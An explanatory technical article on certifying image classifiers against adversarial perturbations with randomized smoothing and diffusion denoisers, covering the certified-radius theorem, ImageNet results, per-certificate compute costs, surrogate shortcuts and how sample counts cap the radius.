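# The compute cost of certifying models with a denoiser, and whether the method can certify multimodal foundation models

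## How a denoiser and a vote produce a robustness certificate

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee against small, deliberate changes to its input. It runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a distance, called the certified radius, within which no change to the image can make another answer win. Since 2020, researchers have put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier so that the method works on models that weren't trained for it. Certifying a single image this way takes thousands of passes through both networks, and most of the evidence for the guarantee comes from models that only sort images into a fixed list of classes.

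The method addresses a weakness common to nearly all image classifiers. An attacker can usually take an image that a network classifies correctly and find a change, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Engineers have proposed many defences, which they usually test by running known attacks against them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that passing such a test shows only that the particular attack used found no adversarial example, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, including changes that no existing attack would produce.

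Size here means the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values running from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A change of norm 1.0 could move one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each.

### From a vote to a radius

The network that runs on each noisy copy is called the base classifier, and the model that takes a majority vote over its predictions is called the smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier used by itself is no more robust than before.

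The noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value receives its own random amount from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve is the noise level, σ. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most frequent answer on a random noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under every change with an L2 norm below

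R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, 0.977 about 2 and 0.999 about 3.1. More noise therefore means a larger radius, as long as the base classifier still gives a consistent answer through it. (The theorem in full also uses the runner-up's probability p_B, with R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to its highest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the shorter formula.)

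A small shift of the image leaves the vote nearly unchanged because the possible noisy copies of two similar images overlap. A noisy copy of one could almost as easily have come from the other. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that, because of this overlap, the share of the vote an answer wins around one image limits the share it can win around the other. Whatever the network, that limit depends only on the first share and the distance between the images. The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 norm of about 97, while the changes in question have norms around 0.5.

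The proof makes this exact by considering every base classifier that gives answer A on a share p_A of the cloud. It finds the one that loses the most votes for A when the image moves a distance d. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, it still gives A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as d is smaller than the radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change there is some classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer flips. Earlier proofs for the same kind of smoothing gave smaller radii.

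The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may have any architecture and any number of parameters, and may even behave randomly. It can also be a chain of two networks, which is what makes denoised smoothing possible.

### Certifying an image and answering a query

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and use it only to pick the candidate answer. They then draw a much larger batch of fresh copies, this time 100,000, and count how many give that answer. The batches must be separate because an answer can lead partly by luck, so reusing the votes that picked it would tend to overestimate its share.

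The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower bound on p_A. The bound exceeds the true value with probability at most alpha, the failure probability, which is typically 0.001. This is usually the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for proportions, which *RRISE* (2026) uses as the standard baseline. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure puts it into the formula in place of p_A and returns the answer with its radius. Otherwise it abstains. If the first batch picks the wrong candidate, the procedure normally abstains rather than issuing a false certificate, because the wrong answer fails to win half of the second batch.

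Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and 9,900 of the 10,000 copies in the second batch give the same answer. The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson bound at alpha = 0.001 is about 0.9865. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 2.21, and 0.25 × 2.21 gives a certified radius of about 0.55. (Using the observed share directly would give 0.58, so the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly.) If an attacker moves this image by 0.25, the answer keeps at least 89% of the vote. At 0.5 it keeps at least 58%, and at 0.55 the guarantee ends. With only 6,000 of the 10,000 votes, the radius would shrink to about 0.05, and with 5,100 the procedure would abstain.

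The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and some researchers object to that. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival, deterministic certificate, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would need many more samples. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the application, though the attacker does not control the error, which comes from the defender's random draws during certification. The argument about samples is weaker for an image like the one above, because lowering alpha from 0.001 to 0.000001 with the same 10,000 samples would reduce its radius only from about 0.55 to 0.54.

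Answering a query takes far fewer samples than certifying the answer. The smoothed classifier can predict by identifying the most common answer among about a hundred noisy copies and running a statistical test between the top two. Certification takes thousands of copies because it requires a precise estimate of a probability close to 1. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds. Those quick predictions were right 65% of the time. The classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

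A certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, the one that would result from an unlimited vote, and a deployed system with a hundred votes only approximates it. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who works near the edge of the radius can therefore push the vote close to even and force the system to abstain at a high rate, although a wrong answer remains unlikely. A certificate also does not show that an answer is correct. A smoothed classifier can be wrong about an image and certifiably give the same wrong answer for every image within the radius, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier answers correctly with a radius of at least a given size.

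### Putting a denoiser in front of a pretrained model

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier recognises noisy images, and ordinary pretrained models mostly do not. At the noise levels used, noisy photographs have almost nothing in common, pixel by pixel, with the clean ones in the training data. The model's votes spread across classes, so p_A falls and the radius shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy images from the start and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. This approach requires a separate training run for every model to be certified, and it does not help a customer who can only send images to a company's classifier and read the answers.

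*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trains a denoiser to go in front of an unchanged classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser, the classifier labels the result, and the vote proceeds as before. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender drew from a known distribution, which is much easier than finding or removing the attacker's change.

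They trained one denoiser for each noise level and compared two training objectives. The first was to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible. The second, called the stability objective, was to make the classifier's prediction on the denoised image match its prediction on the clean one, and it produced better certificates. Training for stability normally requires access to the classifier's internals, but denoisers trained with substitute classifiers also worked on classifiers not used in training. For a standard ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% with no denoiser, 33% with a denoiser trained for that classifier, and 31% with one trained on substitutes. They also applied denoisers to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. These results were still well short of what training classifiers on noise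 could achieve.

The gap closed when better denoisers became available. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn by taking clean images, adding Gaussian noise of varying strength and estimating the original. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took one off the shelf, put an off-the-shelf classifier behind it and trained nothing. (Kyungmin Lee had tried the same combination in 2021, with weaker diffusion models, and reached 41% at radius 0.5.)

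The one technical step is to translate between two descriptions of noise. Smoothing adds noise of size σ to the image and leaves the image itself at full strength. A diffusion model also fades the image as it adds noise. At timestep t of its schedule, the input it expects is

x_t = √a_t × image + √(1 − a_t) × standard Gaussian noise

where a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. Multiplying the smoothing procedure's noisy image by √a_t gives the same form, and the amounts of noise agree when

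σ² = (1 − a_t) / a_t

The procedure therefore looks up the timestep at which this holds, or the nearest one, since schedules have discrete steps. It then scales the noisy image by √a_t and passes both the image and the timestep to the diffusion model. The units are easy to get wrong because diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale is therefore 0.5 on the model's, and the matching value of a_t is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. A radius computed in the model's units must be halved to convert it back to the usual scale.

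A diffusion model generates a picture over hundreds of steps or more, removing a little noise at each. Carlini and colleagues run the model only once. It estimates the noise in the faded noisy image, and subtracting that estimate and undoing the fading gives a complete but blurry estimate of the clean image. This one-shot denoising takes far less compute than running every step. It also gave the classifier more recognisable images, because each further step of the standard process adds fresh noise and makes the model more likely to invent detail.

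An off-the-shelf diffusion model beats a denoiser built for certification partly because it was trained on a wider range of noise, and training on noise levels absent from the test improves denoising at the level tested. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on different noise ranges using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and measured how accurately a fixed classifier recognised their output at a noise level of σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of an ordinary diffusion model.

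### Accuracy on ImageNet, in 2022 and since

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-Large, a classifier with 305 million parameters that gets 88.6% of clean images right on its own. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noise samples each, at three noise levels. The table gives the certified accuracy in percent at each radius. The figure at radius 0 includes every correct answer, whatever its certified radius.

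| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method. Undefended classifiers often score close to 0% under attacks of that size. But the 71.1% and the 29.5% at radius 2.0 come from two different smoothed classifiers, and a user has to choose one. The one that certifies images at radius 2.0 classifies only 60% of images correctly without an attack. The table contains zeros because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 samples certifies a radius of at most about 0.8. At radius 3.0, the best classifiers trained specifically for smoothing were still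 ahead, with 23.4%.

Some later work spends more computation on each noisy copy. *DensePure* (2022) denoises every copy repeatedly over several steps and takes a vote among the results, and *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a little noise after denoising and takes a second, local vote. Both beat one-shot denoising in their own tests. At radii 1.0 and 2.0, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists DensePure at 67.0% and 42.2%, compared with the table's values of 54.3% and 29.5% for the one-shot method. But the gain depends on the extra voting. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues reran DensePure with five repeats per copy. It certified 38.4% at radius 1.0, less than the 41.4% that one-shot denoising reached with the same classifier.

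Lightly retraining the classifier has brought steadier gains. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tune about 1% of a classifier's parameters on denoised images, leaving out images where the original object is no longer recognisable. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, note that a denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. They search for noise that makes this error as misleading as possible and train the classifier on the results. Lei and colleagues go furthest, dropping the separate denoiser and training a single network to label noisy images directly.

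| Method | What it trains | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | nothing | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 1,000 |
| Jang and colleagues | 1% of the classifier | 71.9 | 60.1 | 39.4 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | one network for both tasks | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | the classifier | 74 | 64 | 40 | 100 |

The clearest progress is at the larger radii. At radius 2.0, Jang and colleagues' certified accuracy is almost ten percentage points higher than the original method's, with a classifier less than a third the size. At 0.5, the best result has barely improved. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 74%, but they tested only 100 images, so the standard error is more than four points and the gain over 71.1% may not be real. Their method does beat ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images in the same test, by six points at radius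 0.5 and seven at 3.0, where it reaches 29%.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) replace the single fixed noise level with one vote that picks a level for each image and a second vote, at that level, that classifies it. They prove that the guarantee holds if the chosen level provably stays the same throughout the certified region, and have formalized the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. On ImageNet, one such system certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0, beating the previous method of this kind at each of these radii except 2.0. In their table, the plain diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 does better up to radius 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but it certifies nothing at 2.0.

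The denoiser has hardly changed. Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol published in 2021. Jang, Hedayatnia and Sun and their colleagues all kept it, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still paired it with BEiT-Large.

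## What one certificate costs, and which savings keep it valid

Every noise sample passes through the denoiser before the classifier sees it, so the cost of one certificate is

N × (s × D + M)

Here N is the number of noise samples, s is the number of denoising steps per sample (1 for one-shot denoising), D is the cost of one pass through the denoiser, and M is the cost of one pass through the model that takes the denoiser's output. D and M can be in seconds, arithmetic operations or dollars. The small batch that picks the candidate answer adds about a hundred samples, or 1% when N is 10,000. The procedure uses as much compute on an image when it abstains as when it certifies.

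### Measured times

For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used two fairly small networks, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters followed by a classifier with 87 million. One A100, a data-centre GPU, ran 825 images a second through the pair. At that speed, the 100,000 noise samples they used per image take 121 seconds. Certifying the test set of 10,000 images takes 14 days on one GPU at one noise level, and six weeks at all three.

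Certifying on ImageNet involves larger images and a larger diffusion model than on CIFAR-10. *DiffSmooth* reports that one ImageNet certificate with 10,000 samples took 564 seconds on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. One-shot denoising took 553 seconds, or 98% of the time, and the classifier, a ResNet-50, took 11. Per sample, that is about 55 milliseconds for denoising and one for the classifier. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, denoising took 90 of 97 seconds.

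Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image for their denoiser and classifier, on an A100 with a batch size of 32. This is probably the time for a whole batch, because latency usually means the wait for a result, and all 32 images in a batch wait together. If so, 10,000 samples make about 313 batches and take 469 seconds, which fits the *DiffSmooth* measurement. If each noisy copy added 1.5 seconds instead, 10,000 samples would take 15,000 seconds, or 4.2 hours. That is 27 times the *DiffSmooth* measurement, on a faster GPU, and certifying their 1,000 test images would have taken 174 GPU-days per noise level.

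A third timing supports this reading. Lei and colleagues reran one-shot denoising with a smaller classifier on an A800, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, and each image took 3 minutes 52 seconds. An ImageNet certificate with 10,000 samples therefore takes roughly four to ten minutes on one GPU. At the A800's speed, a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate would take about two seconds.

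### How the work divides between denoiser and classifier

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how the compute divides between the denoiser and the classifier. The ImageNet diffusion model has less than twice as many parameters as BEiT-Large, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues put behind it. But both networks apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so the number of operations also depends on the resolution. One pass of the diffusion model at 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.1 trillion multiply-and-add operations. A ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion, so the denoiser does roughly 270 times as much arithmetic. In measurements, it takes only 50 times as long to run, probably because small networks use a GPU less efficiently.

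BEiT-Large needs much more computation than a ResNet-50 because it cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies nearly all its weights to every patch. *DiffSmooth* notes that Carlini and colleagues ran it on images of 512 by 512 pixels. An image of that size has 1,024 patches and takes about 0.36 trillion operations, so the denoiser did about three quarters of the arithmetic in their system. *DiffSmooth* ran BEiT-Large at 224 by 224 pixels, which takes only about 0.06 trillion operations and raises the denoiser's share to about 95%.

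These shares limit how much compute a more efficient denoiser can save. A denoiser that used no compute would reduce the compute per certificate about 50-fold with a ResNet-50, but only about fourfold with BEiT-Large at the higher resolution. If the denoised images went to a vision-language model with many billions of parameters, that model would account for most of the compute.

### What extra steps and extra votes add

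Methods that denoise each copy several times multiply the largest term in the formula. With s denoising steps and K repeats per noisy copy, *DensePure* requires compute of N × K × (s × D + M). With five steps and five repeats, one certificate based on 10,000 samples needs 250,000 passes through the diffusion model.

Lei and colleagues timed this on their A800. With five steps and one repeat, *DensePure* took 17 minutes 8 seconds per image, 4.4 times as long as one-shot denoising. With five repeats it took 52 minutes 20 seconds, or 13.5 times as long. (The formula would give about 25 times, so running times do not grow exactly in line with the number of passes.)

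*DiffSmooth* adds the extra votes after the denoiser, where each vote takes less compute. With m local votes on each denoised copy, the total compute is N × (D + m × M). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, going from 1 to 21 local votes raised the time per image by 38%, from 564 to 776 seconds. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier takes more compute relative to the denoiser, the same change raised it from 97 to 240 seconds.

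The local votes can also replace some of the denoising. *DiffSmooth* tried 2,000 noise samples with five local votes each, which still takes 10,000 classifier passes but only 2,000 denoiser passes instead of 10,000. By the paper's timings, this should cut the time for a ResNet-50 certificate from 564 seconds to about two minutes. With BEiT-Large, certified accuracy was 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 77.2% and 63.2% for 10,000 samples with 21 votes each. At radius 1.5 it fell from 53.0% to 40.1%. The drop is larger there because 2,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of at most about 1.35, so reaching 1.5 requires the higher noise level, at which the classifier is less accurate.

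The five local votes on one denoised copy must count as one noise sample because they all depend on the same draw of the large noise. Treating them as five independent samples would make the confidence bound too optimistic. The method also needs a classifier trained on noisy images. The team fine-tuned BEiT-Large for 30 epochs, so the results do not apply to a pretrained model used without fine-tuning.

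The following table uses Lei and colleagues' ImageNet timings, all with 10,000 samples per image. The classifiers all have the same number of parameters, far fewer than BEiT-Large has. GPU rental rates vary by provider and change often, so the last column assumes $2 per GPU-hour. The accuracy columns give certified accuracy in percent at three radii.

| Method | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | GPU-hours per 1,000 images | Cost at $2 an hour |
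|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 3 min 52 s | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 | 64 | $129 |
| *DiffSmooth*, 5 local votes | 4 min 41 s | 59.7 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 78 | $156 |
| *DiffSmooth*, 15 local votes | 5 min 35 s | 62.2 | 36.4 | 21.6 | 93 | $186 |
| *DensePure*, 1 repeat | 17 min 8 s | 57.0 | 38.0 | 17.0 | 286 | $571 |
| *DensePure*, 5 repeats | 52 min 20 s | 64.6 | 38.4 | 18.4 | 872 | $1,744 |
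| Lei and colleagues' single network | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 | $3 |

The compute figures are for one noise level, so a study that reports the best of three levels needs three times as much compute. In this comparison, *DensePure* used 13.5 times as much compute and gained 3.6 points at radius 0.5, but lost accuracy at the two larger radii. *DiffSmooth* also did worse here than in its own paper. Lei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their reruns may understate the older methods' accuracy, but the timings don't depend on how well they tuned those methods.

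One multi-step method that uses no voting does improve on one-shot denoising. Carlini and colleagues tested a deterministic sampler, which follows the diffusion model's denoising path without adding fresh noise at each step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised the share of denoised images that a standard classifier classified correctly from 64.0% to 73.0%. With a stronger classifier, the share rose only from 71.6% to 73.1%. The sampler needs 35 passes through the diffusion model per noisy copy. Based on the *DiffSmooth* timings, a CIFAR-10 certificate would take nearly an hour instead of about a minute and a half.

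The "for free" in the title of Carlini and colleagues' paper refers to training, and the method needs more compute for every certificate. Lei and colleagues timed a conventional classifier trained on noisy images, which needs no denoiser, at 80 seconds for 100,000 samples, or about 8 seconds for 10,000. One-shot denoising takes 232 seconds for 10,000. Certifying 1,000 images with the diffusion model, at 10,000 samples each, therefore takes about 62 extra GPU-hours at each noise level. A user who controls the classifier and has many images to certify may do better to retrain it on noisy images.

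### Savings that leave the certificate intact

The certificate is valid only if the defender draws fresh Gaussian noise at the stated level, passes each noisy copy through the same fixed procedure, and uses the actual count of votes in the confidence bound. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so using a denoiser that needs less compute keeps the certificate valid, though a poor denoiser shrinks the certified radius.

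The simplest way to save time is to split the noise samples across GPUs, which works because the samples do not depend on each other. With 100 GPUs, the 564-second certificate takes about six seconds plus overhead, though the number of GPU-hours stays the same. Larger batches can reduce GPU-hours too, because a GPU that processes many images at once is idle less. Lower-precision arithmetic also keeps the certificate valid, as long as the system uses the same precision to certify and to answer queries.

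A smaller denoiser reduces the largest part of the compute. If one needed a tenth of the operations and ran ten times as fast, the *DiffSmooth* certificate with a ResNet-50 would take about 66 seconds instead of 564. In front of BEiT-Large at 512 by 512 pixels, the saving would be about threefold. Whether a small network could denoise well enough would have to be tested, but the CIFAR-10 results are encouraging. Carlini and colleagues traced part of the diffusion model's advantage there to the range of noise it was trained on, which does not depend on its size. Denoisers with about 10 million parameters already exist for image encoders, the networks that turn images into vectors.

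Certifying with a good, slow denoiser and then answering users' queries with a fast one would invalidate the certificate. The guarantee covers the combination of denoiser and classifier that produced the votes. Changing either part makes a different smoothed classifier, whose vote shares nobody has measured.

The denoiser can also use the original image, for example by cleaning it once and using the result to guide the cleaning of all the noisy copies. The proof compares one fixed function's votes on noisy copies of two nearby images. If the function depends on the original image, an attacker's change to that image can also alter the function, and the noise does not hide this effect. A guided denoiser therefore needs a separate proof. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* bases its proof on differential privacy, a theory used to bound how much a change in the input can affect a randomised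 output.

Lei and colleagues save the most compute by dropping the separate denoiser. Their model, rRCM, is a single vision transformer that takes a noisy image and its noise level and outputs a class. They train it in two stages.

The first stage uses no class labels. It takes a clean image, draws one noise pattern, and adds it at two neighbouring strengths. The network turns both versions into vectors, and training pulls these together while pushing them away from the vectors of other images. Repeating this over the whole range of noise links each noisy version to a slightly cleaner one, down to the clean image. A second objective does the same for differently cropped or coloured versions of clean images, because without it the network tends to learn trivial features. The network only has to identify which image a noisy version came from, whereas a diffusion model trained on the same noisy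 images has to reproduce every pixel.

The second stage adds an output layer and trains the whole network on class labels, separately for each noise level. The training also rewards the network for giving the same answer to two noisy copies of one image. The paper reports that a transformer trained from scratch with the second-stage objective had difficulty learning, while the pre-trained one converged smoothly.

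To certify an image, the network still labels 10,000 noisy copies and the usual confidence bound still applies, so the guarantee is the same as before. The time per image falls from 232 seconds to 6, a factor of 39. The paper's abstract gives an average 85-fold reduction compared with diffusion-based methods. On CIFAR-10, where the denoiser was already small, the time falls only from 52 seconds to 16.

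The new network was also more accurate than one-shot denoising with a classifier of the same size, by 1.6 points at radius 0.5 and 5.8 at radius 2.0. At small radii, however, the original system with BEiT-Large as its classifier was more accurate than the new network. Lei and colleagues got their best ImageNet results from a deeper version of rRCM, which beat the original system at radius 2.0 and took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 samples.

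This saving does not extend to certifying an existing model, because rRCM is a new classifier with its own fixed list of classes and a separate set of weights for each noise level. It mainly shows that classifying a noisy image directly takes far less computation than denoising it first.

### Replacing the samples with a prediction

A more radical saving is to replace most of the sampling with a prediction. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict from a clean image the share of votes each class would get. The surrogate learns from the vote shares recorded over 100,000 noise samples for each image in CIFAR-10. To certify a new image, the method first gets the smoothed classifier's answer from 100 real noisy copies. If the surrogate's leading class matches that answer, the method multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000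 and puts the results into the usual confidence bound as if they were real vote counts.

The surrogate takes 18 milliseconds per image instead of 11.5 seconds, which is more than 600 times faster. It also gives a certified accuracy for the whole test set that is close to the real value. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the surrogate gives 42.3% and full sampling gives 43.1%, while sampling with only 100 copies certifies nothing.

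But the individual radii are not guaranteed. The confidence bound accounts for random sampling error, but no sample is drawn here, and the bound does not cover errors in the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate predicts a 99% vote share when the true share is 90%, entering the prediction as 99,000 votes out of 100,000 produces a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the surrogate gave a larger radius than full sampling on 19% to 23% of test images, depending on the noise level and the surrogate's size. On those images, the radius was too large by 27% to 37% on average. The surrogate gave too small a radius on another 27% to 36% of test images. These underestimates don't compromise safety, and they help explain why the overall accuracy looks right.

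They point out that a radius above the sampled one is not necessarily above the true one, because sampling errs on the low side. But with 100,000 samples, this error is small. For the smallest surrogate at σ = 0.25, the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of 0.53 and an average excess of 0.14. Sampling error at that radius is less than 0.01, so many of the larger values must exceed anything the theorem supports. The paper gives the lack of a mathematical basis as the method's main limitation.

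*RRISE* tries to supply one by measuring the surrogate's errors on images set aside for the purpose. For each of these images, the procedure draws real noise samples and computes a lower bound on the vote share of the surrogate's chosen class. It subtracts this bound from the share the surrogate predicted. It then sorts these differences and picks an offset, δ, large enough to cover a chosen fraction of them. For a new image with predicted share q, the radius is

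σ × Φ⁻¹(q − δ)

This step is called conformal calibration. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the radius is provably valid with at least the chosen probability.

With calibration, the chosen probability holds on average over images, whereas the 99.9% in an ordinary sampling-based certificate holds for each image separately. One kind of image could therefore receive an excessive radius every time, as long as such images were rare enough in the calibration set.

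The main results in *RRISE* also allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. A lower failure rate requires a larger offset, which limits the radius even when the surrogate predicts a unanimous vote for an image. The table gives the offset from the paper's tests and the largest radius it permits. The noise level was 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small images with 100 and 200 classes.

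| Allowed failure rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02, radius 0.51 | 0.16, radius 0.10 | 0.10, radius 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14, radius 0.27 | 0.44, radius 0.02 | 0.33, radius 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.22, radius 0.19 | 0.57, none | 0.45, radius 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.40, radius 0.06 | 0.76, none | 0.66, none |

At a failure rate of 1%, which is still ten times the usual rate, the method cannot certify anything on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius it can certify is 0.06, compared with about 0.8 for 10,000 ordinary samples at the same noise level.

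The paper's main accuracy claim, that *RRISE* comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of full sampling, is also doubtful. Its tables list the same certified accuracy for CIFAR-100, 33.91%, at all four failure rates. At two of those rates the offset rules out every certificate, so by the paper's definition the certified accuracy should be zero. The listed accuracy evidently leaves out the offset and therefore does not show how many images the calibrated method certifies.

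A more basic problem is that the calibration proof assumes new images resemble the calibration images, while an attacker designs adversarial examples to be unusual. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network that takes the image as input, so an attacker can look for a change that makes it predict a large vote share where the true one is small. *RRISE* also gives the user the surrogate's answer instead of the smoothed classifier's. Even a correct radius shows only that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same nearby, so the surrogate's answer may still change when the image is altered. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this last problem by taking their answers from a real vote.

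Building a surrogate also takes a lot of compute. The sampling for *Accelerated Smoothing* took 180 to 190 hours, about as long as certifying all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images directly. *RRISE* uses less compute than full sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries, and it takes even more queries to beat methods that stop sampling early. Both papers used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels and classifiers that need no denoiser. Sampling one-shot denoising for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 82,000 GPU-hours at the A800's speed, or $165,000 at $2 an hour, although fewer images might be enough to train a surrogate.

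A surrogate can still save computation without weakening the guarantee if the user relies on it only to allocate samples. It could identify images that are unlikely to get a useful radius, so that the user skips them and certifies the rest with real noise. A wrong prediction would then waste computing time or miss a certificate, but every radius the system issued would still come from a real vote.

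## How many noise samples a certificate needs

Drawing fewer noise samples reduces the compute a certificate needs but also shrinks its radius, by an amount that varies from image to image. The radius is limited by how stable the model's answer is under noise and by how precisely the procedure can measure that stability.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model gives its most frequent answer on 90% of an image's noisy copies. Unlimited sampling would certify a radius of 0.320, and 10,000 samples certify about 0.307, so more samples would add little. If that share is 99.99% instead, unlimited sampling would certify 0.93, but 10,000 samples cannot certify more than 0.80, even if the model gives the same answer on all of them.

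### The ceiling on a unanimous vote

The limit of 0.80 comes from a short calculation by Cohen and colleagues. If the true top-class probability is p, then N independent copies all give that answer with probability p^N. The lower bound on p_A is the value of p at which a unanimous vote has a probability of exactly α, since any smaller value would make the vote even less likely. Solving p^N = α gives p = α^(1/N), and the largest radius that N samples can certify is therefore

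R_max = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001.

| Noise samples N | Lower bound on p_A | Ceiling | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

This ceiling is why certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 is zero at radius 1.0, however good the denoiser and classifier are. As the radius grows, certified accuracy declines gradually, then drops to zero at the ceiling. Images certified at radii just below the ceiling may well be robust at larger radii, but proving it would take more noise samples.

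The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples because the tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly. Even when every sample votes for the same class, a radius of 3σ takes at least 5,114 samples and a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000. Adding more noise makes it possible to reach a large radius with far fewer samples, but it lowers accuracy. To certify a radius of 1.0, a unanimous vote needs about 218,000 samples at σ = 0.25, 301 at σ = 0.5 and 40 at σ = 1.0. At the A800's speed for one-shot denoising, 218,000 samples would take 84 minutes and 301 would take seven seconds.

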